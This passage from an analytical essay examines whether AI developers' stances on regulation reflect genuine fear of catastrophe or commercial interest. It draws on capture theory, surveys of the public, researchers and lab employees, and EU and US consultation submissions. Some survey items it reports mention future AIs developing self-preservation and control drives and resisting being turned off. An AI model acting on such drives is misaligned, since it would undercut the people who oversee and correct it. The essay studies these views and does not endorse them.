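A law can also set its threshold by computing power instead of revenue, and then the number matters a great deal. Sacks objected to a proposed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs, the number of calculations used to train a model. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his estimate that this is about one-hundredth of the computing power behind the leading models, so the law could cover much smaller developers. The capture theory would predict a low threshold, but a worried developer might also choose one because, as VandeHei and Allen point out, safety advocates have long warned about small models that people can download and strip of their protections.

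The rivals may be other large developers, to whom an exemption for start-ups would not apply. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to write their existing practices into law, so that competitors have to match them while they avoid spending more themselves. Karpf (2026) makes this charge against Anthropic in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. He believes that Amodei is sincere, but argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit his company because they would require everyone to do the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. Karpf wrote in September about Amodei's earlier essay. The power to block training, which Amodei added in November, fits the charge less well, because a government could use it against Anthropic.

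History gives the capture theory limited support. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central AI regulator, and evidence of capture would strengthen its case. Yet it concedes that in recent decades technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors. They have more often used existing rules to their advantage.

Sacks has also asked why AI companies need the government's permission to slow down, a question Bolt (2026) endorses in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*. The preceding section gave one answer, that a company that slows down alone puts itself at a disadvantage and removes little of the risk. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) gives another. It models a developer that builds a general-purpose system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. In the model, suitable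 safety standards for both companies work as a commitment that neither could make alone, and the product ends up safer and better than it would without regulation. But weak standards for the specialist alone can reduce safety, so a developer that wants the law to bind its customers but not itself can't use this argument.

### Baptists and bootleggers

Sincere and self-interested supporters often want the same law. The economist Bruce Yandle illustrated this in 1983 with the ban on Sunday alcohol sales in parts of the United States. Baptists supported the ban because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers supported it because it closed their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for a law that also suited the bootleggers.

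In AI, the Baptists would be researchers and campaigners who fear a catastrophe and have nothing to sell, and the bootleggers would be closed developers that profit from strict rules. Both motives can exist within one company. A think-tank leader told Wei and colleagues that some industry supporters of regulation are genuine, but that more self-interested people may co-opt their positions, sometimes by accident.

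This makes it harder to infer a company's motives from its allies. Sincere campaigners may support a bill whose corporate backers are cynical, and a bill that profits a company may still protect the public. Baptists and bootleggers differ over enforcement, since a Baptist would also have wanted the police to arrest the bootleggers. A developer that favours limits on open weights and also accepts intrusive audits of its own closed models is behaving like a Baptist. One that wants limits only on its competitors looks more like a bootlegger.

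### Giving models away

Commercial motives can also produce support for openness. A company that earns its money from advertising, cloud computing or chips may lose little by giving a model away, and every free model makes it harder for competitors to charge for access. Companies that sell chips or cloud computing may even gain directly, because people need computing power to run free models. Meta, which earns its money from advertising and published its Llama models, is the usual example.

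Suppose that two developers, one that gives its models away and one that keeps them closed, both put p at 0.1, and that a limit on open weights would remove a tenth of the risk. With L at 1,000, each gets a benefit of 10. The limit would cost the open developer 20, so it opposes the limit. The closed developer would make a profit of 5, so its c is −5 and it supports the limit. Because the two hold the same view of the danger, an analyst who inferred their beliefs from their lobbying would get one of them badly wrong.

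The theory works less well for a young company whose only product is its models. Such a company gives away something it might have sold, perhaps to win users and recruits. The theory also predicts that a developer will publish its weights while it trails its competitors and stop when it catches up, however dangerous it thinks AI is. A developer that is behind has little to sell and much to gain from lowering its competitors' prices.

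### Warnings as advertising

A chief executive who says that AI could end the world also implies that the company's AI is very powerful. In September 2026, when several developers were calling for restraint, the Associated Press asked experts what the companies had to gain, in an analysis the Los Angeles Times ran as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the investment data company PitchBook, thought the calls for caution were meant to please investors before the companies listed their shares and to prepare for a change in the political climate after the midterm elections. He said the large developers could win money and computing deals at the expense of smaller ones by presenting themselves as the safest bet, which he described as "a wall or a moat", with safety "as the reason".

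Sarah Shoker, a former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the agency that talk of extinction distracted from present harms such as the military use of AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, said the companies' talk was weakening the political will to act. In Yandle's terms, Kokotajlo is a Baptist who thinks the bootleggers have taken over the campaign. Anthropic replied that it had called for regulation for several years, and OpenAI pointed to a recent pause in training its most advanced models. The critics know the industry well, but they were judging motives, and the analysis has no data on how investors respond to warnings.

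Anthropic's stock market listing two months later shows how much money was at stake. The company raised $81 billion by selling shares at $83 each, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*). Business Today estimated that Amodei and his six co-founders each still held a stake worth more than $18 billion. Anews reported that on the day trading began, Amodei warned of misuse and loss of control, and promised to take as long as necessary to make models safe. The shares closed 17 per cent up, at $97.17 (AP, 2026, *Anthropic Surges In Market Debut After Biggest IPO On Record*).

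Anthropic's nine-month revenue was about 13 times what it had been a year earlier. That growth is enough to explain why investors wanted the shares, so the rise should not be credited to the warnings. Ortutay also reports that some investors were nervous about a regulatory crackdown under a Democratic-led Congress. If they had expected strict rules to protect Anthropic from competition, they should have welcomed a crackdown.

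Warnings can also reduce a company's sales. According to Ramzanali and Lenhart, the Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models on national security grounds, and lifted the restriction within weeks. Ramzanali and Lenhart don't show that Anthropic's warnings prompted the order, but a company that says its product could help attackers gives officials a reason to restrict it. A restrictive stance can also drive away customers. The Department of Defense designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in a dispute that raised questions such as whether language models should have a role in lethal autonomous weapons. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* recounts that a federal judge granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction on 26 March.

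If warnings of catastrophe reliably increased AI sales, one would also expect more companies to issue them. Mistral's leaders dismiss such warnings, and Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told Trump in September that there was too much alarmism.

Some of the warnings also predate the businesses. Amodei was working on the risks of AI by 2016, five years before he co-founded Anthropic and about seven before it sold access to Claude. Altman made his remark about the end of the world in 2015, before OpenAI had anything to sell. So the companies can't have invented these fears to market products, though their leaders may since have exaggerated or downplayed them when it suited them.

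The early dates make it hard to separate belief from interest. A founder who fears misuse is likely to build a closed company, and a closed company profits from rules against open weights. The company's interest then matches the founder's belief because that belief led to the business model. Comparing only companies with the same business model, the usual way to control for a confounder, would leave out any influence belief had on the choice of business model.

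Karpf tests Amodei's priorities by asking whether he was worried enough to delay going public, which he wasn't. Altman does better on this test, since Business Today reported him saying that OpenAI had put off its own listing to address safety concerns. Yet Karpf doubts Altman's sincerity and accepts Amodei's. A delay is also weak evidence of concern about safety, because Ortutay reports that investors are worried about an AI bubble, and a company might wait for purely financial reasons.

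### Reputation with recruits and customers

Amodei says that safety helps Anthropic compete. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that many recruits joined because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He says other companies become much more interested in the practice once a few recruits have done this, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He calls this a "race to the top", in which competition for talent and trust pushes the whole industry towards safer conduct.

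This account fits both explanations. A developer who fears a catastrophe has good reason to make safety profitable, because competitors will then copy it even if they don't share the fear. But a developer without that fear also has reason to adopt safety practices if they attract scarce engineers. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's steps against catastrophic risk have also made its models more reliable and controllable, which has helped it win business from large companies. A company could therefore find such research worth funding even if it saw no chance of catastrophe.

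The explanations predict different behavior once the race to the top succeeds and every competitor has adopted a practice. The practice then no longer sets a developer apart, but it still costs money. A developer that adopted it for its reputation would be tempted to weaken it quietly, while one that adopted it out of fear would keep it. Amodei says that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Such sacrifices would be better evidence of its motives than the recruiting advantage, if an outsider could check what the company lost and what it gained in return.

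### Using safety to keep the law weak

The commercial argument so far has been that companies talk about danger to get strict rules, but many critics think they appeal to safety to get weak ones.

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. They spoke to a current and a former congressional staffer, academics and researchers, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Two members of the team coded the transcripts independently, and the other two settled disagreements.

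Most interviewees worried that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none. Only three discussed using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted that this was happening. One was the economist quoted above. The other said that developers weren't yet seeking regulation to protect themselves from competitors because they hadn't turned their products into successful businesses. That reason no longer holds for a company with $33.2 billion in nine-month revenue, so the finding may be out of date. The economist's reason is less dated, at least for the most advanced models, but it doesn't cover the smaller ones that Sacks is worried about.

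The interviewees also described how companies exert influence. Agenda-setting, such as a company promoting its own safety framework as the natural model for a law, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence through academic research in 10, and the selective release of information in 9. Officials' deference to technical experts and famous executives came up in 7, as did influence through the media. Most interviewees did not think that American policy on general-purpose AI had already been captured. These are the impressions of a small group, recruited partly through the researchers' own contacts, and they predate the main American laws on advanced AI. They do show that people who watched the lobbying closely were more concerned about too little regulation than about too much.

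Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, explain how work on safety can have this effect. Their main example is testing models for dangerous capabilities. In their safety frameworks, companies describe these tests as rigorous enough to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards, but when legislators propose regulation, the same companies say the science of testing is too young. In 2023 OpenAI told the US government that risk evaluation was "nascent" and that officials should help it mature. In 2024 Amodei cited the same immaturity as a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early" in California. More research makes the voluntary frameworks look more credible, which weakens the case for a law.

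Yew and Judge do not claim that the safety techniques fail, or that companies necessarily misdescribe them. As the preceding section explained, an honest developer also has a reason to avoid detailed rules while the science is young. But a developer can't easily defend rejecting every law that would rely on the tests if it trusts them to clear its own models for release.

A company can also support a weak law to prevent a strong one. Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025), in *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, give the example of facial recognition. When campaigners wanted to ban police from using it in 2019, several technology companies began to say they favoured regulation. With Microsoft's support, Washington State then passed a law that provided for optional audits and consultation instead of a ban. Brennan and colleagues feared the same outcome when Amodei called for a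 federal transparency standard in 2025. A standard that required disclosure and stopped states from requiring more would let companies carry on much as before. They also note that Altman told Congress regulation was "essential" but fifteen months later was lobbying against what they call a minor safety provision in California.

Sacks and Brennan's group both accuse Anthropic of shaping regulation to suit itself, but Sacks expects it to want rules that are too strict, while Brennan's group expects it to want rules that are too weak. If an analyst can cite Stigler whenever a company supports a bill, and Yew and Judge whenever it opposes one, then the commercial explanation fits either position and doesn't predict which one the company will take. For such an explanation to be useful, the analyst has to specify in advance which rule would profit which company.

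### Interests on the side of reassurance

People and companies that play down the danger also have commercial interests. Huang's company sold chips, and a slowdown would have reduced its sales. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and investors in start-ups generally do better when start-ups face fewer rules. Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy* argues that Marc Andreessen's opposition to regulation benefits his firm's large portfolio of AI companies. It also reports that Meta, which opposed regulation too, had thirty lobbyists.

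Two of Wei and colleagues' interviewees independently mentioned Mistral. Cédric O, a former senior French official who had been known as a critic of the technology industry, co-founded the company and then lobbied for a provision in the European Union's AI Act that would have exempted it. Another interviewee said that executives who oppose regulation often argue that the people who build AI understand it and therefore aren't afraid of it. Accepting this argument means relying on the judgment of the people with the most to lose from regulation.

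Open release can also bring legal advantages. Yew and Judge report that Google asked the European Union to leave open-source software out of the AI Act, arguing that it was vital to innovation, and that the final law exempts much of it. The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta, IBM and Oracle, asked for similar exceptions in California. Because "open source" has no settled meaning for AI models, a company may face lighter regulation if it can get its products called open.

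None of this shows that the sceptics are insincere, any more than Anthropic's share price shows that Amodei is. But the same tests should apply to both, including whether the view is older than the commercial interest and whether holding it has ever hurt the company. A company's response to a liability law can also help test its claims that AI is safe. If it thinks catastrophic harm is nearly impossible, it should expect a law that makes developers pay only for such harm to cost it almost nothing, apart from legal fees and the risk of mistaken claims. A company that calls catastrophe a fantasy but fights such a law as a threat to its existence may see more danger than it admits.

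### Where the explanations disagree

Either a developer's view of the danger or its commercial interest could explain many of its positions. The informative cases are those in which the two would lead it to take opposite positions.

The predictions below apply to a developer that thinks the measure would work and has no other reason to support or oppose it. A "worried" developer thinks a catastrophe is reasonably likely, and an "unworried" one thinks it very unlikely.

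| Case | Prediction from belief about danger | Prediction from commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| An unworried closed developer considers a ban on publishing capable models | Opposes it or takes no position | Supports it, because the ban removes a free substitute |
| A worried developer that gives models away to weaken competitors considers the same ban | Supports it | Opposes it |
| A worried large developer considers a law that exempts small companies and demands more than it already does | Supports it | Opposes it |
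| A worried developer considers a weak federal law that would override stricter state laws | Opposes it | Supports it |
| A worried developer finds that its new model could help attackers, and a public warning might lead officials to suspend sales | Gives the warning | Stays quiet |
| A worried developer has a costly safety practice that all its competitors have now copied | Keeps it | Weakens it if recruits and customers won't notice |
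| A worried developer with unsolved safety problems could list its shares while demand is strong | Delays, as Altman says OpenAI did | Lists |

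## Surveys: do individuals who see more danger want stricter rules?

Most members of the public have little commercial stake in AI, so their answers can show how views of danger relate to policy preferences with little influence from business interests. AI researchers have more at stake, and AI developers' employees have even more. Both groups are closer to the companies than the public is, but commercial interest and self-selection make their answers harder to interpret.

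### The American public

Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, analysed an online survey of 1,099 American adults from May to July 2023. The sample matched the census on age, education, race, gender, income and region. Respondents rated their agreement with four statements about risk from 1 to 7. One was "AI is likely to cause human extinction", and the others were that robots or AIs may harm the respondent personally, people in the United States, or future generations. Each person's perceived risk was the average of their four ratings.

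Three more statements, such as "I support government regulation that slows down AI development", measured support for slowing AI down. Another three measured support for bans on developing AI smarter than humans, on data centres large enough to train it, and on developing sentient machines.

People who perceived more risk wanted more restriction. Perceived risk had a correlation of 0.60 with support for slowing AI and 0.64 with support for bans, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. When Bullock and colleagues controlled for demographics, politics, exposure to AI, and trust in government, AI companies and the technology, the link shrank but remained substantial. A person 1.6 points higher on the risk scale would be about 0.8 points higher on support for slowing AI and about one point higher on support for bans.

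This is good evidence that worry and support for restriction go together, but the worry may not be about catastrophe. Respondents gave the extinction statement an average of 3.86, slightly below the midpoint, and the statement about future generations 5.07. Someone who feared only job losses and surveillance could therefore score high on worry. Respondents answered both sets of questions in one sitting, so a general dislike of AI could have raised their scores on both. Bullock and colleagues ran a standard check for this and found no sign of a serious problem, though they say the check isn't definitive.

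People who trusted AI companies more were less keen to slow AI down, even at the same level of perceived risk. Executives presumably trust their own company more than the public does, so an executive could share the public's fears and still think that the company needs no outside control.

### Researchers who disagree about catastrophe

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked more directly about catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The 111 who replied rated nine statements from 1 to 5, including "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". They also said when we should build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Field defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The options were never, "eventually,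 but not soon", soon but not as fast as possible, and as fast as possible.

Field drew a network of the answers, linking any two that had a statistically significant correlation of at least 0.25. The network showed two groups of beliefs. People who thought the risks overstated also tended to think that future AIs would be tools without goals of their own, that we could always turn them off, and that we should build AGI sooner. In the other group, concern about catastrophe went with expecting advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control. Field describes the link between when people wanted AGI and how serious they thought the risk was as one of the strongest in the data. Respondents who wanted AGI soon rated the statement that we can always turn off badly behaved AIs 3.4 on average, while those who wanted it never to be built rated the statement 1.8.

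So the experts who saw more danger wanted slower development. But the timing question wasn't about laws or release, and a researcher could want AGI to arrive late and still distrust any government that tried to delay it.

Field also compared people by their work:

| Statement (1 = strongly disagree, 5 = strongly agree) | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
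| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Safety researchers answered very differently from academics and people in industry, who differed little from each other. People in industry were slightly more likely than academics to call the risks overstated, as a commercial explanation would predict, but they were also the least likely of the three groups to call safety work a waste of time. The groups were tiny, however. The averages for safety researchers are all multiples of 1/7 and those for industry are multiples of 1/14, which suggests that about seven safety researchers and 14 people in industry answered. Most of the safety researchers had taken part in a Cambridge fellowship on AI safety, and people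 who apply for one are probably already worried.

Wording also made a large difference. About 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, yet 43 per cent agreed that such risks were overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both statements. An analyst who used only one statement to identify who was "worried" would misclassify many of them.

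Field suspects that much of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. In the survey, 63 per cent of respondents knew little or nothing of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Those who knew the term better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, and people who are already worried may read more about safety.

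Field also tried to change participants' views of the danger by having each read one of four texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings about technology, and the fourth was a news article that did not mention catastrophe. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but by too little to rule out chance. If the warnings had worked, Field could have tested whether changing someone's view of the danger also changed how fast they wanted development to go.

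Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, measured perceived danger and policy preferences but did not report whether the two were related among individuals. In October 2023 they surveyed 400 registered American voters and 120 experts who had published at top machine-learning conferences. Respondents rated the likelihood and impact of 18 harms from advanced AI over the next decade or two, from monopolies to human extinction. Asked "what should we do about risks from advanced AI?", they chose whether to accelerate progress, maintain its pace, slow it down or pause it indefinitely.

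Voters thought the harms were more likely and more damaging than experts did, and more of them wanted to slow or pause development. This looks like the pattern in Bullock and colleagues' data, but it compares only two groups, which also differed in age, occupation and nationality. Within each group, the most worried people may have been no more supportive of a slowdown than the least worried. Voters were also more likely than experts to want technology companies to manage most of the risk (about 26 per cent compared with about 15 per cent), which doesn't fit the pattern. Gruetzemacher and colleagues published their anonymised data, so anyone could check whether the link holds among individuals.

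### Earlier surveys on publication and company practice

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey that covered access to models, which neither of those expert surveys did. It ran in September and October 2019, the year OpenAI released its GPT-2 text generator in stages because it feared misuse. The team contacted 3,030 researchers with papers at two leading conferences, and 524 answered at least some of the questions.

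Fifty-nine per cent of respondents agreed that research institutions, including companies, should practise pre-publication review, meaning that they seriously discuss the ethical implications before they publish. Researchers who thought AI safety deserved higher priority, or who knew more about it, were more likely to agree. But Zhang and colleagues defined safety broadly, as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend, so a researcher who worried only about self-driving cars could also want safety to have higher priority. The result links support for pre-publication review to an interest in safety, but not necessarily to fear of catastrophe.

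Only 22 per cent of researchers said that scientists must share the trained model every time, while 84 per cent said so of a general description of the methods. Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between academic and industry researchers on sharing. Their sample may have missed some industry staff who are more protective of their models, because it left out those who build products and seldom publish.

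*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* surveyed 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society in April and May 2023, out of 92 invited. They rated 50 statements about what companies trying to build AGI should do, on a scale from −2 to 2. Staff at the leading developers agreed most, with an average rating of 1.54, compared with 1.36 for people in civil society and 1.16 for academics. Nearly everyone agreed with testing for dangerous capabilities and with outside audits of models. About 14 per cent disagreed with the statement against unsafe open-sourcing, one of the highest levels of disagreement in the survey.

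The survey had no question about how large respondents thought the risk was, so it can't show whether the more worried ones wanted stricter practices. Some of the 50 practices also came from what the companies already did or planned to do, which gave their staff an easy reason to agree. The statistical test of the difference between groups counted each rating separately, although each person gave dozens, so the difference looks more certain than it is.

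### Who chooses to answer

All four expert surveys depended on volunteers, so self-selection could distort their results if those who took part differed from those who didn't. The response rates were 1.5 per cent for Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 10 per cent for Field and 17 per cent for Zhang and colleagues. The 2023 survey had a response rate of 55 per cent, but its organisers had chosen whom to invite.

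If worried researchers are more likely to reply, a survey will exaggerate how worried the field is. Self-selection can also create a correlation where none exists. For example, a field of 800 researchers might include 400 who are worried about catastrophe and 400 who are not, with half of each group supporting strict rules. Worry and support would then be uncorrelated. But worried supporters and unworried opponents might enjoy arguing about AI, so that 20 per cent of them reply, compared with only 5 per cent of worried opponents and unworried supporters. The survey would then receive 40 replies from each of the first two groups and 10 from each of the other two. Among those who replied, 80 per cent of the worried would support strict rules, compared with 20 per cent of the unworried.

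Nobody knows whether this happened in Field's survey. Bullock and colleagues' results are less vulnerable to this problem because their respondents came from general survey panels and had not volunteered out of an interest in AI.

### The people who work for developers

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies published an open letter, Pacing the Frontier (2026). It warned of "a real risk" that AI would advance faster than people could understand or control it. It asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, reproduces a count by Andrew Trask, who searched the list of names that evening and divided the totals by headcounts from LinkedIn:

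| Company | Signatories | Headcount on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The figures are rough, particularly for Google, which employs far more people than the headcount indicates. Still, Anthropic's share is about three times OpenAI's, and Anthropic's leaders warn of catastrophe most often. That fits the idea that companies whose leaders stress the danger employ more people who want restraint.

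But signing was easier at some companies than at others. Anthropic's chief executive and several of its co-founders signed, so a junior employee there risked little by joining them. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* reports that two non-profits, including the advocacy group Encode, supported the campaign. More than nine in ten Anthropic employees had not signed by that evening. They may have disagreed with the letter, thought it too weak, or never seen it.

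As with the 2023 Statement, a signature doesn't show how much danger someone sees. thezvi, who strongly supports the letter, points out that people could sign it without thinking it was time to slow down. The signatories' comments express different levels of concern. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and said that humanity must coordinate to survive. Laura Weidinger of Google compared AI to electricity and asked for more care in how companies introduce AI.

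Two Anthropic researchers were more explicit in September. One of them, Jacob Coxon, resigned and wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He said that executives and senior researchers chose milder words for the press but expressed fear in private. He also suggested a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*.

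Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. International Business Times quotes him as putting the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade". Scripps News' *‘Gambling with our lives’* reports his estimate as under 10 per cent, but the direct quotation is more likely to be right because a reporter can easily misread the ">" sign. Hubinger added that current models were not an extinction threat.

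Coxon told Axios that he had left after four months, two months before any of his shares would vest, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. Giving up the shares is evidence that he was sincere, but it doesn't verify his account of what his colleagues believe. People who resign in public are also an extremely self-selected group, since employees who see little danger have no reason to announce it.

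Coxon and Hubinger both think AI could kill everyone, but Coxon left Anthropic, while Hubinger was still working there when he replied. Coxon's description of the company helps explain how someone so worried could stay. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic researcher quits over ‘out of control’ AI fears*, he wrote that its staff understood the stakes but believed that "no one else will act responsibly", so they had to build the technology themselves. He said that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed how much was at stake. If he is right, the two companies' employees differ in how much danger they see, yet both companies are racing to build AI.

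### Why a link among people need not hold among companies

These surveys don't show that companies which see more danger will also want stricter rules, because a company's position is not the average of its employees' opinions. Executives decide it, investors press them about growth, and lawyers consider the legal risk of each public statement.

Suppose two companies with 100 employees each are considering a limit on open weights. In both, 90 per cent of worried employees and 10 per cent of unworried employees support the limit. One company gives its models away to weaken its competitors, and the other sells closed access.

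| | Company that gives models away | Company that sells closed access |
|---|---|---|
| Worried employees | 80 | 20 |
| Worried employees who support the limit | 72 | 18 |
| Unworried employees who support the limit | 2 | 8 |
| All employees who support the limit | 74 | 26 |
| Effect of the limit on profit | Loss | Gain |
| Company's position | Opposes | Supports |

Across all 200 employees, the correlation between worry and support is 0.8, stronger than any that Bullock and colleagues found. Yet the company with the more worried staff opposes the limit, because its executives decide based on profit. A survey that accurately measured the employees' views would therefore predict both companies' positions wrongly.

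Employees and companies also diverged over the July letter. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reports that Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist for AI, signed it, while Meta declined to comment. Mistral staff signed too, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI*, although Mistral's chief executive has called warnings of extreme risk a distraction. By contrast, thezvi found xAI conspicuously missing from the list, even though Elon Musk has warned about AI for years.

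Employees can sometimes change what a company does. In 2018 more than 3,000 people at Google signed a petition against Project Maven, a computer vision project for the American military, and Zhang and colleagues say that Google let the contract lapse as a result. In their survey a year later, 31 per cent of researchers said they would resign, or threaten to, if their employer decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons. The Maven petition asked Google to give up a contract, whereas the 2026 letter asked the government to act, so a company could endorse it without changing anything it did.

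## Policy submissions: what organisations told governments

Governments planning new rules often invite written comments, and an organisation that replies has to state its position under its own name. The replies are therefore a better guide to what companies want than surveys of their employees. They are also easier to compare than speeches, because many organisations answer the same questions within a few weeks of one another. But organisations know that officials, reporters and competitors may read their replies, so a submission is better evidence of what an organisation asked for than of what it believes about the danger.

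### Europe's consultation in 2020

Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2023), in *AI Regulation in the European Union*, studied replies to the consultation that preceded the EU's AI Act. The European Commission ran it from February to June 2020 and received 1,216 contributions. The researchers excluded private citizens, anonymous respondents and organisations outside the EU. Of the remaining 505, 201 were businesses or business associations, 109 were non-governmental organisations (NGOs), 85 were academic institutions and 110 were others, such as trade unions and public authorities.

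Six questions measured concern. Respondents rated, from 1 (not important at all) to 5 (very important), the worries that AI may endanger safety, breach fundamental rights, discriminate, act in ways nobody can explain, make it harder for injured people to get compensation, or be inaccurate. Six more questions measured how strict respondents wanted the rules to be. They covered the importance of mandatory requirements on training data, record-keeping, information about a system's purpose, accuracy, human oversight and liability. Each respondent's score on each measure is the average of its answers to that set of questions.

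| Respondents | Concern about AI | Preferred strictness |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses and business associations | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic institutions | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| NGOs | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses were less concerned than every other group and wanted looser rules, though their scores were well above the midpoint of 3. The type of organisation accounted for just under a fifth of the variation in each score, so organisations of the same type often disagreed.

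The wording may make businesses look more supportive of regulation than they were. Respondents rated each requirement as part of "a possible future regulatory framework", so a company that wanted no framework could still say that human oversight would be an important part of one. No question mentioned catastrophe. Businesses differed least from academics, by 0.24 points, on the closest question, which was whether AI may endanger safety, and most, by 0.60 points, on whether AI may act in ways that nobody can explain.

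Tallberg and colleagues expected a wider gap between businesses and everyone else in countries with stronger AI industries. They rated each country's commercial AI sector with an index based on measures such as the number of AI companies per head and the funding of start-ups. On their estimates, the gap in concern grows from 0.3 points in a country that scores 0 on the index to 0.9 in one that scores 10, and the gap in preferred strictness grows from 0.2 to 0.8. Only the first increase is statistically significant, but Tallberg and colleagues count both as support for their theory. Commercial interests could explain this pattern, since businesses in those countries have more to gain from light rules. The pattern could also arise if experience with AI makes the people who sell it less worried and everyone else more so.

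Technology companies fit the general pattern less well. Their concern averaged about 3.6, compared with 4.0 for other businesses, yet they wanted rules almost as strict (4.06 compared with 4.22). An appendix to the study swaps the labels for the two groups, but only the main text's version is consistent with the overall business average of 3.92 for concern. The difference in concern is only marginally significant. If it is real, the companies closest to the technology worried less without wanting noticeably laxer rules, which fits poorly with the idea that concern determines preference.

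Tallberg and colleagues compared concern about AI with support for stricter rules only across countries, not across individual organisations. In countries where respondents were less concerned on average, such as Finland, they also tended to want laxer rules. But this could happen even if concern had no influence on anyone's preferences. Suppose every business answered 4 to every question and every other organisation answered 5. A country with a larger share of businesses among its respondents would then have lower averages for both concern and strictness, although no business was more worried or stricter than any other. Since each respondent answered both sets of questions, an analyst could test whether the more worried businesses wanted stricter rules than the less worried ones.

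Even if concern about AI did predict support for regulation, commercial interests could explain the link. Tallberg and colleagues assume that the profit motive makes businesses both less worried and less willing to accept strict rules. If so, the profit motive is a confounder, and concern may have no effect of its own.

Few of these businesses resembled today's AI developers. Technology companies and their associations sent 52 of the 201 business replies, and Anthropic did not yet exist. Tallberg and colleagues quote, for example, the French aerospace company Thales, which complained that the consultation focused more on concerns than on opportunities.

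### Ten thousand replies to the White House

Several large developers did take part in a more recent American consultation. In February 2025 the White House asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan. *Comments Received in Response to*, the page of replies published by the federal research programme NITRD, gives the plan's purpose as finding ways to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance".

Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, a working paper from the Harvard Kennedy School, analysed all 10,068 replies. They used a language model to sort them into six worldviews:

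| Worldview | Main features in the instructions to the model |
|---|---|
| Accelerationist | Stresses speed, competitiveness and deregulation, and often sees regulation as a barrier |
| Responsible AI advocate | Stresses fairness, accountability and transparency |
| Open AI innovator | Supports open-source AI, open data and wide access |
| Safety advocate | Puts reducing long-term and catastrophic risks first, and calls for safeguards |
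| Public interest AI | Stresses public welfare, inclusion and civil liberties |
| National security hawk | Treats AI as a strategic asset in global competition and defence |

Carvão and colleagues first compared how OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash classified comments. Their labels matched about 99 per cent of the time for the kind of organisation that had written a comment and about 85 per cent of the time for its worldview. The team chose Gemini, which was cheaper, for the full analysis and had it give each comment a primary and a secondary worldview. Gemini discarded 485 comments as unserious, off-topic or too vague. After some corrections by hand, 16 of the remaining comments came from companies the team called Big Tech, 249 from smaller technology companies and venture capital firms, and 9,318 from "civil society", a category that included individuals, trade associations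 and companies such as PepsiCo.

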